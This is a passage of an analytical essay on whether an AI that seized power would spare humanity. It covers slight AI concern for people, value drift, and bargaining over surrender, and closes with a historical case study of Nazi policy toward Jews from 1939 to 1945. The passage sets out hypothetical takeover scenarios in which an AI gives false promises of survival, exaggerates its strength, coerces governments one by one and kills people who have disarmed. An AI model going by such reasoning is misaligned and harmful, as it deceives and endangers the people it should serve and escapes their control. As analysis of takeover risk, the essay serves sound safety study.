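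Several of these outcomes, such as an AI editing humans or freezing their morals, are terrible but leave people disempowered rather than dead. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that the future will be good than to expect extermination. Soares said that arguing with Christiano had moved him somewhat toward expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them. Greenblatt would count severe warping as death, because his definition includes turning people into someone extremely different without their informed consent.

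Christiano also doubts that it is so hard for an AI to care about people in a way they would find tolerable. If they hate its help, it can stop and try something else. It can also always leave them alone, which doesn't require a theory of what they really want. This argument is persuasive for an AI that cares what people want. But an AI might merely like having humans around, as a collector likes butterflies, and then it would have no reason to ask them.

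### Whether slight caring buys a slight share

A reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI could care slightly about people without spending even a slight share of its resources on them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly liked having people around might likewise choose an extra galaxy over them every time.

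Suppose an AI measures everything in stars and adds up the total. It spares people only if it values their survival at more stars than it loses by sparing them. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses three galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, a month's delay loses about 25 billion stars, or about three for every living person. Another reader imagined an AI that valued each person at a thousandth of a star and thought it would slow down for people's sake, but by this arithmetic it would wait only about a quarter of an hour.

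An AI that divided its resources among its goals would behave very differently. Suppose it spends $x$ on its main goal and $y$ on people, and maximizes

$$(1-w)\ln x + w\ln y.$$

It then gives people a fraction $w$ of whatever it owns, however rich it becomes. If $w$ is a billionth, that is 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay. This follows from the logarithms, which make each extra star worth less to an AI that already has many.

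Greenblatt replied that by "slight motivation" he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything, so an AI with only the shopper's sort of preference doesn't qualify. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare people just because they were using some of it first. But humans often care in another way, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

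His critic accepted this as a description of humans and of minds made of competing parts, but thought it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Neither had evidence that could settle the point. Greenblatt's definition makes it easier to defend his claim that slight motivation would usually be enough, but harder to defend the claim that an AI would have such motivation.

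The critic also thought that a weak liking for people might not last through a long plan. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of sparing people in a single quick choice. If its plan for the Earth has five stages and it reconsiders at each stage with the same odds, it has a one in 100,000 chance of sparing them throughout.

Some AIs might follow a rule against killing people, no matter how many stars they could gain by breaking it. Such a rule would prevent extermination but perhaps not extinction, since an AI could obey it while encouraging people to stop having children.

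### When slight concern fails

Even an AI with the right kind of concern might let people die. Greenblatt thinks slight concern would not be enough to save them if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one part in a million of what it valued. An AI that valued everything 1 percent less for each year of delay would lose about one part in 1,200 in a month, roughly 800 times his limit. To stay within the limit, it could discount the future by only about 0.001 percent a year, far less than humans typically do.

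Competition between AIs has a similar effect. Suppose two equally strong AIs double their industry every year and will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industry. If one of them pauses for a month to protect people, its industry falls about 6 percent behind and its share drops from 50 percent to 48.6 percent. It loses nearly 3 percent of what it would otherwise have received, whereas an AI without rivals would lose one part in 60 billion. If industry doubled every month, the pause would cut its share to a third.

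If two rival AIs both paused, each would keep half and lose almost nothing. So rivals that cared slightly about people would want to agree to slow down together, and people's survival would depend on whether each AI could check that the other was keeping to the agreement. An AI that expected war would find it hardest to slow down, because a few days' lead might decide who won.

Rivalry also gives the least caring AI much influence over the planet. Greenblatt notes that if only some of the AIs wanted rapid industrial growth, it would still happen unless the others made a deal with them or fought them. If five AIs each had an independent 90 percent chance of being willing to keep the Earth livable, the chance that all five were willing would be only 59 percent. But just one AI has to be willing to build a sealed shelter, as long as the others leave the shelter alone. A world of several AIs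 therefore looks worse for the biosphere, and for the billions of people who depend on it, than for the survival of the species.

One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that people seem most likely to survive a takeover if a single AI gets so far ahead that no one can threaten it. This is awkward because Greenblatt, among others, finds such a sudden lead implausible.

An AI might also never get around to protecting people. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely. The danger is greater if growth is fast, because an industry that doubled every year could overheat the planet in about a decade, and an AI that planned to protect people later might act too late.

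Finally, an AI might want people to be a certain way, and a faint concern for their survival would do little to protect them from that. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could come to want something specific from them, such as people who always approve of its answers or never break the law. Living people would be a poor way to get either. Greenblatt thinks this is a minor source of deaths, because an AI that reflected on such a wish would probably end up wanting something less tied to existing people, though the same reflection could also weaken its kindness to them.

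### Other powers that want people alive

People couldn't secure their survival through trade. Yudkowsky points out that the weaker party's output need not be worth more than its land or sunlight, which the stronger party could take. This holds even though, as economists since Ricardo have shown, two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at producing everything.

The AI might spare humans because someone else would reward it for doing so, a possibility Greenblatt gives more weight than the AI's own kindness. The AI might later meet aliens who care about humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what they predict the other would reward. Even if very few such parties cared about humans, they might offer enough, because keeping humans alive would take so little of the AI's resources.

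Soares accepts that aliens might buy humans, but thinks the AI would most likely sell them stored brain scans, with the people themselves already dead. Another reader doubted that many aliens would mind humanity's absence in particular if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead. Greenblatt mentions that an outside party might even pay the AI to harm people as part of a threat. Trade is a real possibility, but it is too speculative to rely on.

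### What current models value

Researchers can at least study the preferences of existing models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted numerical values to the choices that language models made. Their method, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives each outcome an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The chance that a model prefers outcome A to outcome B is then

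$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is worth one unit more than B and both spreads are one unit, the model should choose A about 76 percent of the time. A model whose choices all fit one set of numbers has coherent preferences. One whose choices don't fit is answering more or less haphazardly.

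Larger models fitted better. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, takes this as evidence that language models acquire particular values in training and aren't neutral tools. But a coherent set of preferences could rank human survival high or low. *Utility Engineering* also concludes that a model's values may neither purely mirror its training data nor follow simple rewards, so training an AI on kind writing may not be enough to make it kind.

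Christiano thinks messy preferences are more likely to include some kindness. The results may weaken that argument if preferences become tidier as models grow, but it could still hold, because even an AI with perfectly consistent preferences could care about a thousand different things.

Heylighen (2026) is much more optimistic in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things' values, according to Heylighen, grow out of their need to maintain themselves, whereas language models produce outputs for others and get their goals from users' prompts. Language models also absorb human values along with human knowledge, so Heylighen rejects the idea that one could combine great intelligence with just any goal, and considers a rogue AI the wrong thing to worry about.

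If that is right, this kind of takeover would be very unlikely. But if one happened, it would be evidence that the AI had acquired aims of its own and that absorbing human values hadn't restrained it. The optimistic account would have been wrong about the takeover, and it might be wrong about the survivors for the same reason. The AI could still have absorbed a little concern for people, though too little to keep it from taking over.

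Tests of today's models also can't show what a model would do with power it has never had. Yudkowsky points out that people who seem to have no ambition have never been offered the universe, and the same reasoning applies to kindness. A model that says it would protect humanity is giving an answer that its developers rewarded and that requires no sacrifice. Such answers are somewhat reassuring, because a model that openly wished people dead would be more worrying, but they are weak evidence about whether a ruling AI would give up 25 billion stars.

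### Whether the motive would last

An AI's slight concern for people could protect them for much longer than option value, but that concern would have to survive the AI's reflection on its own values and then persist in every copy and successor. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that it wouldn't, according to a footnote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One participant in the debate with Christiano compared kindness to religion. People in earlier ages would have been shocked that their descendants do nothing for the gods. The descendants stopped because they no longer thought "gods" was a useful category, not because they had become callous. A superintelligence might similarly decide that living people deserve no more consideration than all the people who could exist, and replace them with others it thought better.

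Another participant answered that an AI with any kindness would foresee this and steer its own development so that it stayed recognizably kind. That is plausible for changes it can foresee. An AI that wants people alive has a reason to keep wanting that, just as an AI that wants stars has a reason to keep wanting stars. Yudkowsky's lazy AI is a different case because it can build a hardworking successor and still be lazy, whereas building a successor that kills people would defeat the aim of keeping them alive.

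Reflection is one danger, and Soares suggests that power might be another, corrupting an AI in some way of its own as it corrupts humans. Copying errors are also a danger, because small risks add up. If each redesign of the AI had a 1 percent chance of removing its concern for people, that concern would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 redesigns, which would take just over eight years at one a month. For it to have a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns, the risk per redesign would have to be about one in 9,500.

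An AI would have strong reasons to prevent errors when copying its goals, since such errors could spoil the goals it cared about most. If it could preserve its main goals, it could probably preserve a minor one too, provided it still wanted to after reflecting on it. Reflection would then be a bigger threat to the minor goal than copying errors, and nobody has observed a superintelligence reflecting on its goals.

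The AI's motive for sparing people could also weaken over time and still protect them. Greenblatt thinks that after a few decades the AI could give people an entire star, and that this loss would be negligible compared with the original delay. The AI that counts in stars would then give up one star to spare people, rather than 25 billion. An AI that valued all of humanity at ten stars would let people die during its first expansion, but would have no reason to kill any who survived it. If it no longer cared about people at all, it would still take their star.

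## Judging a promise of survival in return for surrender

An AI might care too little about people to protect them, but people could try to bargain for their lives before the takeover was complete, while they still had something to offer. They would give up whatever power they had left in return for the AI's promise to let them live.

### Why an AI might offer terms

An AI that expected to win a war against people might still prefer a settlement. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the world's resources. If it fought, the AI would get 72 percent of the original resources on average (0.9 × 0.8), and people would get 8 percent. Both sides would therefore do better under any settlement that left people with between 8 and 28 percent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a similar example with even odds. The AI would have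 a further reason to settle if it still needed human labor, because a war could kill the technicians who kept its machines running.

Patel and Shulman discuss how an AI might offer survival in return for surrender. Shulman thinks governments would have to deal with an AI that could release a devastating disease much as they deal with a nuclear power. At first, the AI might ask governments only to leave it alone while it built robots that could survive without people. It might spread a slow-acting disease and give the cure only to those who surrendered. It could also offer a government advanced technology and point out that another country would take the deal if that government refused. A takeover story by the researcher Joshua Clymer also includes surrender offers.

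Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He thought that leaders might rather lose most of their population than all their power. Shulman replied that the leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true.

### How surrender undermines the promise

Once people had disarmed, the AI would almost certainly win a war and lose very little by fighting it, so it would no longer have a military reason to leave them a 28 percent share. People could foresee this and might fight, even though both sides would have preferred the settlement.

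*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

In Fearon's account, this problem can arise even when no one is greedy or hiding their intentions. A rising state may sincerely want a deal but be unable to commit to it, because it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may attack first because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. For people facing an AI, that peace might not include their survival.

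Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of what is at stake, and waiting would reduce the declining side's chance of winning by $\Delta$. If both sides are patient, the declining side prefers to fight now when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

If surrender cut people's chance of winning a war from 10 percent to zero, they would prefer to fight if war destroyed less than about 9 percent of what was at stake. If it destroyed more, they would do better to surrender, because even an AI that was certain to win would concede something to avoid the damage. Powell's model assumes that fighting is as destructive after the shift in power as before it. But killing a disarmed population might do an AI hardly any damage, in which case people could count on keeping very little. Their labor would improve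 their position for as long as the AI would lose output by killing them.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. Fighting an AI would solve it only if people defeated the AI permanently. If they only damaged it, they would have to choose between surrendering and fighting again when it recovered.

### What happened when civil war armies had to disarm

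Civil wars provide some evidence, because the two sides usually have to merge their armies if they make peace. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 percent of civil wars. Rivals in civil wars often agreed on the political issues, but the talks failed because each side would be helpless once it had laid down its weapons. During the negotiations over Rhodesia, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would let his opponent have every seat in parliament as long as his own side had the army.

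Walter studied 41 civil wars, 17 of which led to formal negotiations. An outside power guaranteed the settlement in six of those, and all six succeeded. Only two of the other eleven succeeded, in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had an organized army that could launch a surprise attack.

These results probably overstate how much guarantees achieve. Outside powers may choose wars that are easier to settle. Walter also counted a massive foreign army as a guarantee only if it brought peace, and counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years. Sudan's 1972 agreement passed that test, but the government abandoned it in 1983 and the war resumed. An AI's promise would be even harder to enforce, because people living under an AI that watched everyone probably couldn't take up arms again as Sudan's rebels could.

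### When surrender is the better choice

Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of keeping control if they resist, and everyone dies if they lose. If they surrender, they survive without power with probability $q$, the chance that the AI keeps its promise. Let keeping control be worth 1, death 0, and survival without power $v$. Resisting is then worth 0.1 and surrendering is worth $qv$, so surrender is better when

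$$q > \frac{0.1}{v}.$$

| Value of survival without power | Surrender is better if the chance of the AI keeping its promise is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 or less | Never |

People who think life without power is half as good as life with it should surrender even if they think the AI has only a one-in-four chance of keeping its promise. Those who think life without power is only a tenth as good should always fight.

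The AI might also spare people it had defeated, perhaps because it cared about them slightly. If they would survive defeat with probability $r$, the condition becomes

$$q > \frac{0.1}{v} + 0.9r.$$

With $v$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 50 percent, $q$ would have to be above 65 percent. An AI seeking surrender therefore has a reason to seem merciless toward anyone who resists, whatever it intends.

The AI could also exaggerate its strength. Suppose people really had a 50 percent chance of keeping control and thought life without power was half as good. Surrendering would then be no better than resisting, even if the AI was certain to keep its promise. But if the AI convinced them that their chance was only 10 percent, they would surrender even if they thought it had only a 25 percent chance of keeping its promise.

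The promise would be very weak evidence that the AI would spare people who surrendered. Fearon shows that an announcement carries no information if a party loses nothing by making it, because each party will announce whatever gets it the best deal. An AI that planned to kill everyone would make the same promise as one that planned to spare them. Suppose 30 percent of the AIs that might make such an offer are honest. People who value life without power at 0.5 should accept, even though they would be betrayed 70 percent of the time. Nazi officials gained compliance with assurances of resettlement and work that their victims had little means of checking. An AI could prove it was able to kill by releasing a disease in one town, but no similar demonstration could prove that it would never do so again.

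An AI could get better terms by approaching governments one at a time. A country holding out alone might have only a 1 percent chance of keeping control, so with $v$ at 0.5 it should surrender if the AI had more than a 2 percent chance of keeping its word. If every country reasoned this way, they would all accept a promise they should have rejected together. Shulman adds that the AI could threaten individual leaders with death that day, which might make them surrender even when their country would do better to resist.

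### Conquerors with an audience

Some conquerors have kept such promises because they had more people to conquer. Mongol armies in the thirteenth century often spared cities that surrendered promptly and massacred those that resisted. Suppose an army lost 1,000 soldiers each time it stormed a city, and a reputation for mercy made each later city 20 percentage points more likely to surrender. That reputation would save 10,000 soldiers on average with 50 cities left to conquer, 200 with one left, and none once every city had fallen.

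The Mongols sometimes broke their promises even when they still had other cities to persuade to surrender. Merv surrendered in 1221 after its governor received assurances, but they killed most of its people, sparing some craftsmen. The Persian historian Juvayni, who worked for the Mongols, wrote that they also massacred the people of Balkh after the city submitted, because an enemy prince was still fighting nearby and they didn't trust its submission. Ibn al-Athir, who wrote closer to the time, reported that they spared Balkh. If Juvayni was right, the Mongols cared more about the risk that Balkh would help a rival than about a reputation for mercy.

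Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. Atahualpa offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver in return for his freedom, and his subjects delivered several tons of gold. While the treasure was arriving, he was useful as a source of gold and as a hostage whose orders restrained the Inca armies. By July 1533 the Spanish had melted down the gold, reinforcements had arrived, and there were rumors of an army coming to free him. Pizarro then had him executed. Pizarro still had an empire to conquer, but the people watching a conqueror give him a reason to keep a promise only if they would object to his breaking it. Many people in Cusco had supported Atahualpa's brother in a civil war and were glad to see Atahualpa dead.

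If countries surrendered to an AI one after another, it would have a reason to treat the first ones well until the last had surrendered, but that reason would then disappear for all of them. Good treatment of the early countries would therefore be weak evidence of how the AI would treat people later, since an AI planning to kill everyone would probably treat those countries well too.

### Trading instead of surrendering

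Salib and Goldstein accept that a treaty between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue. They propose that, before any takeover, governments instead let AIs make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. People might then sell an AI computing time in return for a cancer cure, for example. Courts could enforce a deal of that size, and both sides would want peace to keep trading.

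In one version of the model, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, while peace without trade is worth 3,000 to each side. If trade added 500 a year, it would take just over four years for peace to be worth more than an attack. Each side would still have to expect the other to keep the peace, because attacking is the best response to an opponent who is about to attack.

In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Salib agreed that the model in his paper with Goldstein doesn't apply to an AI so much stronger than people that it has nothing to fear from a war. The paper concludes that such an AI would kill people whether or not they had given it rights, unless it still gained by trading with them. But Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. Even an AI that was better than people at every job might hire them for the less valuable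 ones, to free its own time for the rest.

In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky objects to relying on trade because people's work might be worth less to the AI than the land they live on, and that objection applies here too. Salib and Goldstein concede that keeping people alive might not be worth the trouble if the AI were short of something people need, such as energy.

Another objection is that granting AIs rights could be a step toward surrender. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's warning that people would no longer be allowed to shut down AIs that had rights. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including limits on self-improvement and buying weapons, but these would bind an AI only while human courts could punish it.

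Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about AIs that already have power over people. If several AIs held power, people could flee to the one that treated them best. A single ruling AI might act like an autocrat who taxes people instead of robbing them, because it would benefit from their future output. Even an AI with no long-term stake in people might trade with them if they could withhold what they would produce later. But the last two protections work only if the AI values human output, so they might last only for the three to ten years in which it needed human labor. Fleeing to a rival would help only if the rival wanted people.

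### What could make a promise credible

People might disarm in stages, giving up some weapons each time the AI kept a promise. Walter points out that both sides know there will be a stage after which one of them can't defend itself, and that the other only has to wait for it. Powell shows that bargaining can avoid war if each concession shifts power only slightly. But the side making the concessions could then give up nearly everything without any single concession being worth fighting over.

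To avoid this, people could keep one weapon permanently. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. Suppose the system could destroy 20 percent of an AI's industry, and the AI would gain 5 percent by killing everyone. If the AI halved the possible damage each year by building spare plants, the system would stop deterring it after two years. People could check that they still controlled the system, but they might not be able to tell whether the AI had hidden plants or had found a way to disable the system.

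The AI could also limit its own strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some of its new power so that others don't attack it first. An AI might leave power stations under human control or delay building robots. Inspectors would still have to find every robot factory, but they could check these limits more easily than the AI's intentions, because a robot factory is a large building that uses a lot of electricity.

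A rival AI might guarantee the promise. According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs its own interest in the settlement, enough force to punish whoever breaks it, and a visible commitment such as troops on the ground. People could see a rival's machines standing guard, but they couldn't easily tell whether the two AIs had made a private deal or were the same AI.

The guarantor would also have to stay. Fighting resumed in Laos and Vietnam after outside forces withdrew. Shulman observes that the Spanish gradually subjugated the local allies who had helped them defeat the Aztecs. The people of Tlaxcala, their most important ally, did better than most. They kept some self-government and tax privileges for generations, partly because they could appeal directly to the king in Spain, bypassing local officials.

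The AI might also let people inspect its code. Game theorists have shown that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once, because each can be written to cooperate only with a program that will do the same. But a modern AI is a network of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from them what it would do after a surrender. People could confirm that a file matched one they had studied before, but they would also have to know that the file was the AI in charge, and that it wouldn't later change itself or build a successor without the same commitment.

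Finally, the AI might be disposed to keep its bargains. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveler stranded in the desert and a driver who offers a ride to town in return for payment on arrival. Once in town, the traveler gains nothing by paying. But if the driver is a good judge of character and foresees a refusal, the traveler never gets a ride. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its consequences, recommends not paying. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, recommends paying, because travelers who follow that policy get rescued.

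An AI that wanted people to surrender would be in the traveler's position. Suppose people surrender to an honest AI with probability $a$ and to a dishonest one with probability $1-a$, where $a$ measures how well they can tell the two apart. If the AI gains $G$ from their surrender and loses $C$ by keeping its promise, honesty is the better policy when $a(G-C) > (1-a)G$, or

$$\frac{C}{G} < 2 - \frac{1}{a}.$$

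If people judge an AI's honesty with 60 percent accuracy, honesty is better for the AI than lying when keeping people alive takes less than a third of what it gained. If it takes only a billionth, their judgment needs to be only very slightly better than a coin toss. At exactly 50 percent accuracy, honesty is never better. People who would surrender to any AI that made the right promise give it no reason to be honest, because they would surrender just as readily to a liar.

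A promise of survival in return for surrender works only if the AI follows something like functional decision theory, which people would find hard to verify. They could check whether it had kept earlier bargains, but a dishonest AI would have kept those too while it still needed their trust. A dishonest AI might also be so persuasive that people trusted it more than they would trust an honest one. They would then judge its honesty correctly less than half the time, and would do better to ignore its assurances and look at what power it let them keep.

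## Testing the reasoning against Nazi policy toward the Jews, 1939 to 1945

After Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, it held millions of Jews who could do little to resist. For about two years Nazi officials mostly planned to expel them, expecting many to die in the process. By May 1945 Germany and its collaborators had murdered nearly six million Jews. The officials left many records of how useful they thought their captives were, what they feared from them and what they told them. These records can be used to test the reasoning about usefulness, threat and promises against a case where subjugation ended in extermination.

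### From expulsion to murder

Before the war, the regime drove Jews out of Germany by taking away their jobs, property and legal rights. Most of the country's 500,000 Jews had left by 1939, according to First Things' review of the historian Christopher Browning's *The Origins of the Final Solution*. The conquest of Poland brought about two million more under German rule. The German historian Hans Mommsen explained in *Prof. Hans Mommsen*, an interview with Gordon, Morris Reich and Goldberg (1997), that forced emigration couldn't keep up with the growth of German territory.

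Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, proposed expelling 7.5 million Poles and 500,000 Jews from western Poland, which Germany had annexed, into the General Government, the part of Poland it occupied without annexing. Browning (2023) recounts in *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution* that the planners wanted to put the Jews on a reservation around Lublin, partly because the marshes there might kill many of them. The expulsions caused chaos, and in spring 1940 Hermann Göring, who ran the war economy, and Hans Frank, who governed the General Government, brought them almost to a standstill.

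The Germans first used ghettos to hold Jews until they could deport them. In September 1939 Himmler's deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, ordered officials to gather Jews in cities on railway lines. Browning compared the ghettos to warehouses in an interview with Rees, in *The Ghettos*. But Berlin had not ordered sealed ghettos. In a passage quoted by Michman (2024), Browning attributes the sealed ghettos to local officials who had to improvise when the expulsions failed. In December 1939 Friedrich Uebelhoer, who governed the district of Łódź, estimated that the city had about 320,000 Jews and judged that he couldn't remove them at once. His circular, excerpted in Michman's *Judenräte, Ghettos, „Endlösung“*, ordered a closed ghetto as a provisional measure. The Germans sealed it in May 1940 with about 160,000 people inside and expected to empty it by August.

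By then they were considering sending the Jews overseas. Himmler suggested this in late May, as France was collapsing, with an African colony perhaps as the destination. In the same memorandum, he rejected physical extermination as "un-German and impossible". Franz Rademacher, a junior official in the Foreign Office, separately proposed the French island of Madagascar, and by June 18 Hitler had told Mussolini about the plan. It would have moved some four million people to an island where, according to The New York Review of Books, a Polish commission had found room for 7,000 families at most. It also depended on defeating Britain, because Germany needed open seas and British merchant ships. The planning stopped when Germany failed to win the Battle of Britain.

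Systematic killing began with the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. The Einsatzgruppen, mobile SS and police units with about 3,000 men, at first shot mainly Jewish men of military age and community leaders. In late July Himmler sent nearly 19,000 more men and authorized local auxiliary police, who numbered 33,000 by December. The killers now also shot women and children in large numbers. Between August 26 and 28 they murdered 23,600 Jews at Kamenets-Podolsk in Ukraine. Browning thinks that by mid-September the policy was to kill every Jew throughout the occupied Soviet territories.

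The fate of the other Jews of Europe was still unsettled. *Initiating the Final Solution* (Browning 2003) cites a memorandum of September 2 by Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer who organized deportations from the region around Łódź. Höppner complained that he couldn't plan properly until he knew whether the deported Jews were to have a tolerable life in the long run or die. Hitler had been putting off the deportation of Germany's own Jews until the Soviet Union was beaten, but in mid-September he decided to begin it. The first train left for Łódź on October 15. Two days later Heydrich refused a Spanish offer to move some 2,000 Spanish Jews to Morocco, arguing that they would be out of reach of the measures planned for after the war. Within a week the regime had banned Jewish emigration, and on November 1 work began on a killing center at Bełżec, in the Lublin district.

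Gassing began at Chełmno, near Łódź, on December 8. Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka followed in 1942, as did mass gassing at Auschwitz. In *The Development of Holocaust Research*, Browning writes that 75 to 80 percent of the victims were already dead when Germany lost the battle of Stalingrad in early 1943. Several earlier schemes had barely started or never started, and *From Persecution to Genocide* (2023) observes that mass murder was the exception.

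### Cumulative radicalization

Mommsen called this escalation cumulative radicalization. Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, describes it as a build-up of forces within the regime that pushed one another into ever more radical measures and became increasingly hard to deflect. Officials created emergencies through their own decisions, then adopted harsher policies to end them.

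Officials in Łódź shut Jews in the ghetto because they expected to expel them within months. The inmates had lost their jobs and customers, so they soon ran out of money for food, and hunger and disease spread. In July 1941 Höppner passed on a warning that there might not be enough food for all of them that winter. He suggested that killing those who couldn't work with some quick-acting agent might be more humane than letting them starve. That autumn the regime sent another 20,000 Jews and 5,000 Roma into the ghetto. An essay on Mommsen published by Yad Vashem lists the resulting pressure among the causes of the Chełmno killing center. *Improvised Genocide?* (2009) notes that the possibility of killing ghetto inmates had come up explicitly before these deportees arrived.

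The regime's structure made it hard for anyone to back down. Its offices competed for Hitler's approval, and Browning observes that nobody could beat a rival by proposing moderation. Hitler often expressed wishes rather than giving orders, which left objectors without a clear decision to challenge. In 1942 Frank protested to Hitler that Himmler was removing Jewish workers from arms factories in the General Government, and Hitler told him to settle it with Himmler.

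Mommsen also blamed the failure of a larger SS project to settle ethnic Germans across the conquered east. Men like Adolf Eichmann, who organized deportations, and Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, originally spent about 80 percent of their working time on this project and about 10 percent on Jews. When the resettlement failed almost completely, Mommsen told Gordon and colleagues, murdering the Jews became a kind of substitute, and was the only part of the program that the SS carried through.

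### What Hitler intended

Historians have long disagreed about how much of this was Hitler's plan. In 1979 the historian Tim Mason described two camps. Intentionalists explained Nazi policy by Hitler's ideas and decisions. One of them, Lucy Dawidowicz, argued that he had conceived of killing the Jews as early as 1918 or 1919. Functionalists such as Mommsen put more weight on improvisation and on rivalry between offices. Mommsen called Hitler a "weak dictator", one who avoided decisions of principle and let his subordinates fight things out. Martin Broszat, also a functionalist, thought there had never been a comprehensive decision, only a series of separate killing operations that grew into a program.

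Browning describes himself as a moderate functionalist. He thinks Hitler made the key decisions but before 1941 had no settled plan to murder every Jew. His most persuasive argument, from his 2023 article, is that if Germany had shipped the Jews to Madagascar, historians would now cite the plan as proof that Hitler had worked out their fate long before.

Most historians now accept that there were several decisions rather than one, and that the crucial period was 1941 and early 1942. They still disagree about the dates and about Hitler's mood. Browning dates the turn to total murder to September and October 1941, when German armies were advancing again and Hitler was euphoric. Philippe Burrin also dates it to that autumn, but attributes the decision to Hitler's frustration at a war that was dragging on. Christian Gerlach dates it to December, when the United States entered the war and the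 Jews lost any value they had as hostages. First Things questions whether Hitler waited even until August, because he had ruled millions of Jews since 1939 and habitually thought about populations in racial terms.

Documents may never settle this, because Hitler disliked paperwork and the SS destroyed many of its most important files. But Browning's dating fits Heydrich's refusal of the Spanish offer seven weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Before that refusal, Germany had wanted Jews out of Europe by almost any route. If expulsion was still the aim, it is hard to explain why Heydrich turned down a chance to expel 2,000 Jews.

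Critics of the functionalists object that explaining murder by structures excuses the murderers. Mommsen discusses this charge in *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship* (2009), and the historian Nicolas Berg accused him of treating accomplices as merely passive partners. The danger is real, because an account of pressure on the food supply can easily leave out the man who suggested poison. But Mommsen spreads the blame more widely than an account centered on Hitler does. He held generals, diplomats, civil servants and the respectable middle class responsible, and thought that fanatics could not have carried out the murders alone. Browning adds that studying decisions restores a sense of human agency. Particular people caused the food crisis in Łódź, and the regime could have ended it by giving the inmates more food.

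### Starving the inmates or putting them to work

The Germans who managed the ghettos disagreed about what to do with them. Browning distinguishes the attritionists, who were content to let the inmates die of hunger and disease, from the productionists, who wanted the inmates to work for their upkeep. Walter Emmerich, who headed the General Government's economic division, made the productionist case in a speech quoted in *Krakow Ghetto*. He wanted to give the ghetto enough work for its output to balance its consumption.

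In Łódź the productionists won on October 18, 1940, when the authorities accepted that the ghetto would last. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Łódź (Litzmannstadt)*, the authorities approved a loan of 3 million marks for food and workshops, but set rations at prison level and drew them from the worst food available. Productionists prevailed in Warsaw too. Browning (2004), in *The Origins of the Final Solution*, therefore rejects the idea that the ghettos were at this stage a disguised method of gradual extermination. The managers wanted output and knew that starving people produced little.

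Ghetto managers could use only what nobody else had claimed, because the Nazi racial hierarchy put Jews last in line for food, behind Poles who were themselves living at bare subsistence. Browning told Rees, in *The Nazis' priorities*, that the regime put Jews to work as a reluctant, temporary concession to the war, without giving up its longer-term aims.

The labor camps outside the ghettos were worse. In 1940 some 21,000 Jews dug border fortifications, built roads and worked on water-control projects in the General Government. Labor officials wanted to pay Jewish workers 80 percent of the Polish wage to keep them strong enough to work, but many German employers refused to pay it or stopped hiring Jews. One night in August, the SS seized 7,296 people in the Lublin district, including many with certificates proving they already had jobs. Globocnik's camps worked some of their prisoners so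 hard that the water-control projects had to send them home.

In 1941 a police captain named Meissner found that each water-control camp for Warsaw's Jews had cost four and a half times as much to build as the work done there was worth. He had earlier blamed the Jewish council for sending inferior workers. Gamsej Wielikowski of the Jewish Self-Aid Society pointed out that before the war, Polish workers had found this kind of labor so exhausting that they had to rotate every three weeks, and that the Jews now doing it had been underfed for 20 months. By October only 600 of Warsaw's Jews still worked in camps outside the ghetto. German officials had concluded that such labor wasn't worth having, but their own policies had largely caused the low output.

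### Łódź and the hope of survival through labor

The Łódź ghetto lasted longer than any other large ghetto in occupied Poland because of what it produced. Chaim Rumkowski, the German-appointed head of its Jewish administration, built up workshops that made uniforms, boots and other goods. He reasoned that the Germans wouldn't kill people whose work they needed. Jacob Gens in Vilna and Ephraim Barash in Białystok also hoped that labor would save people in their ghettos.

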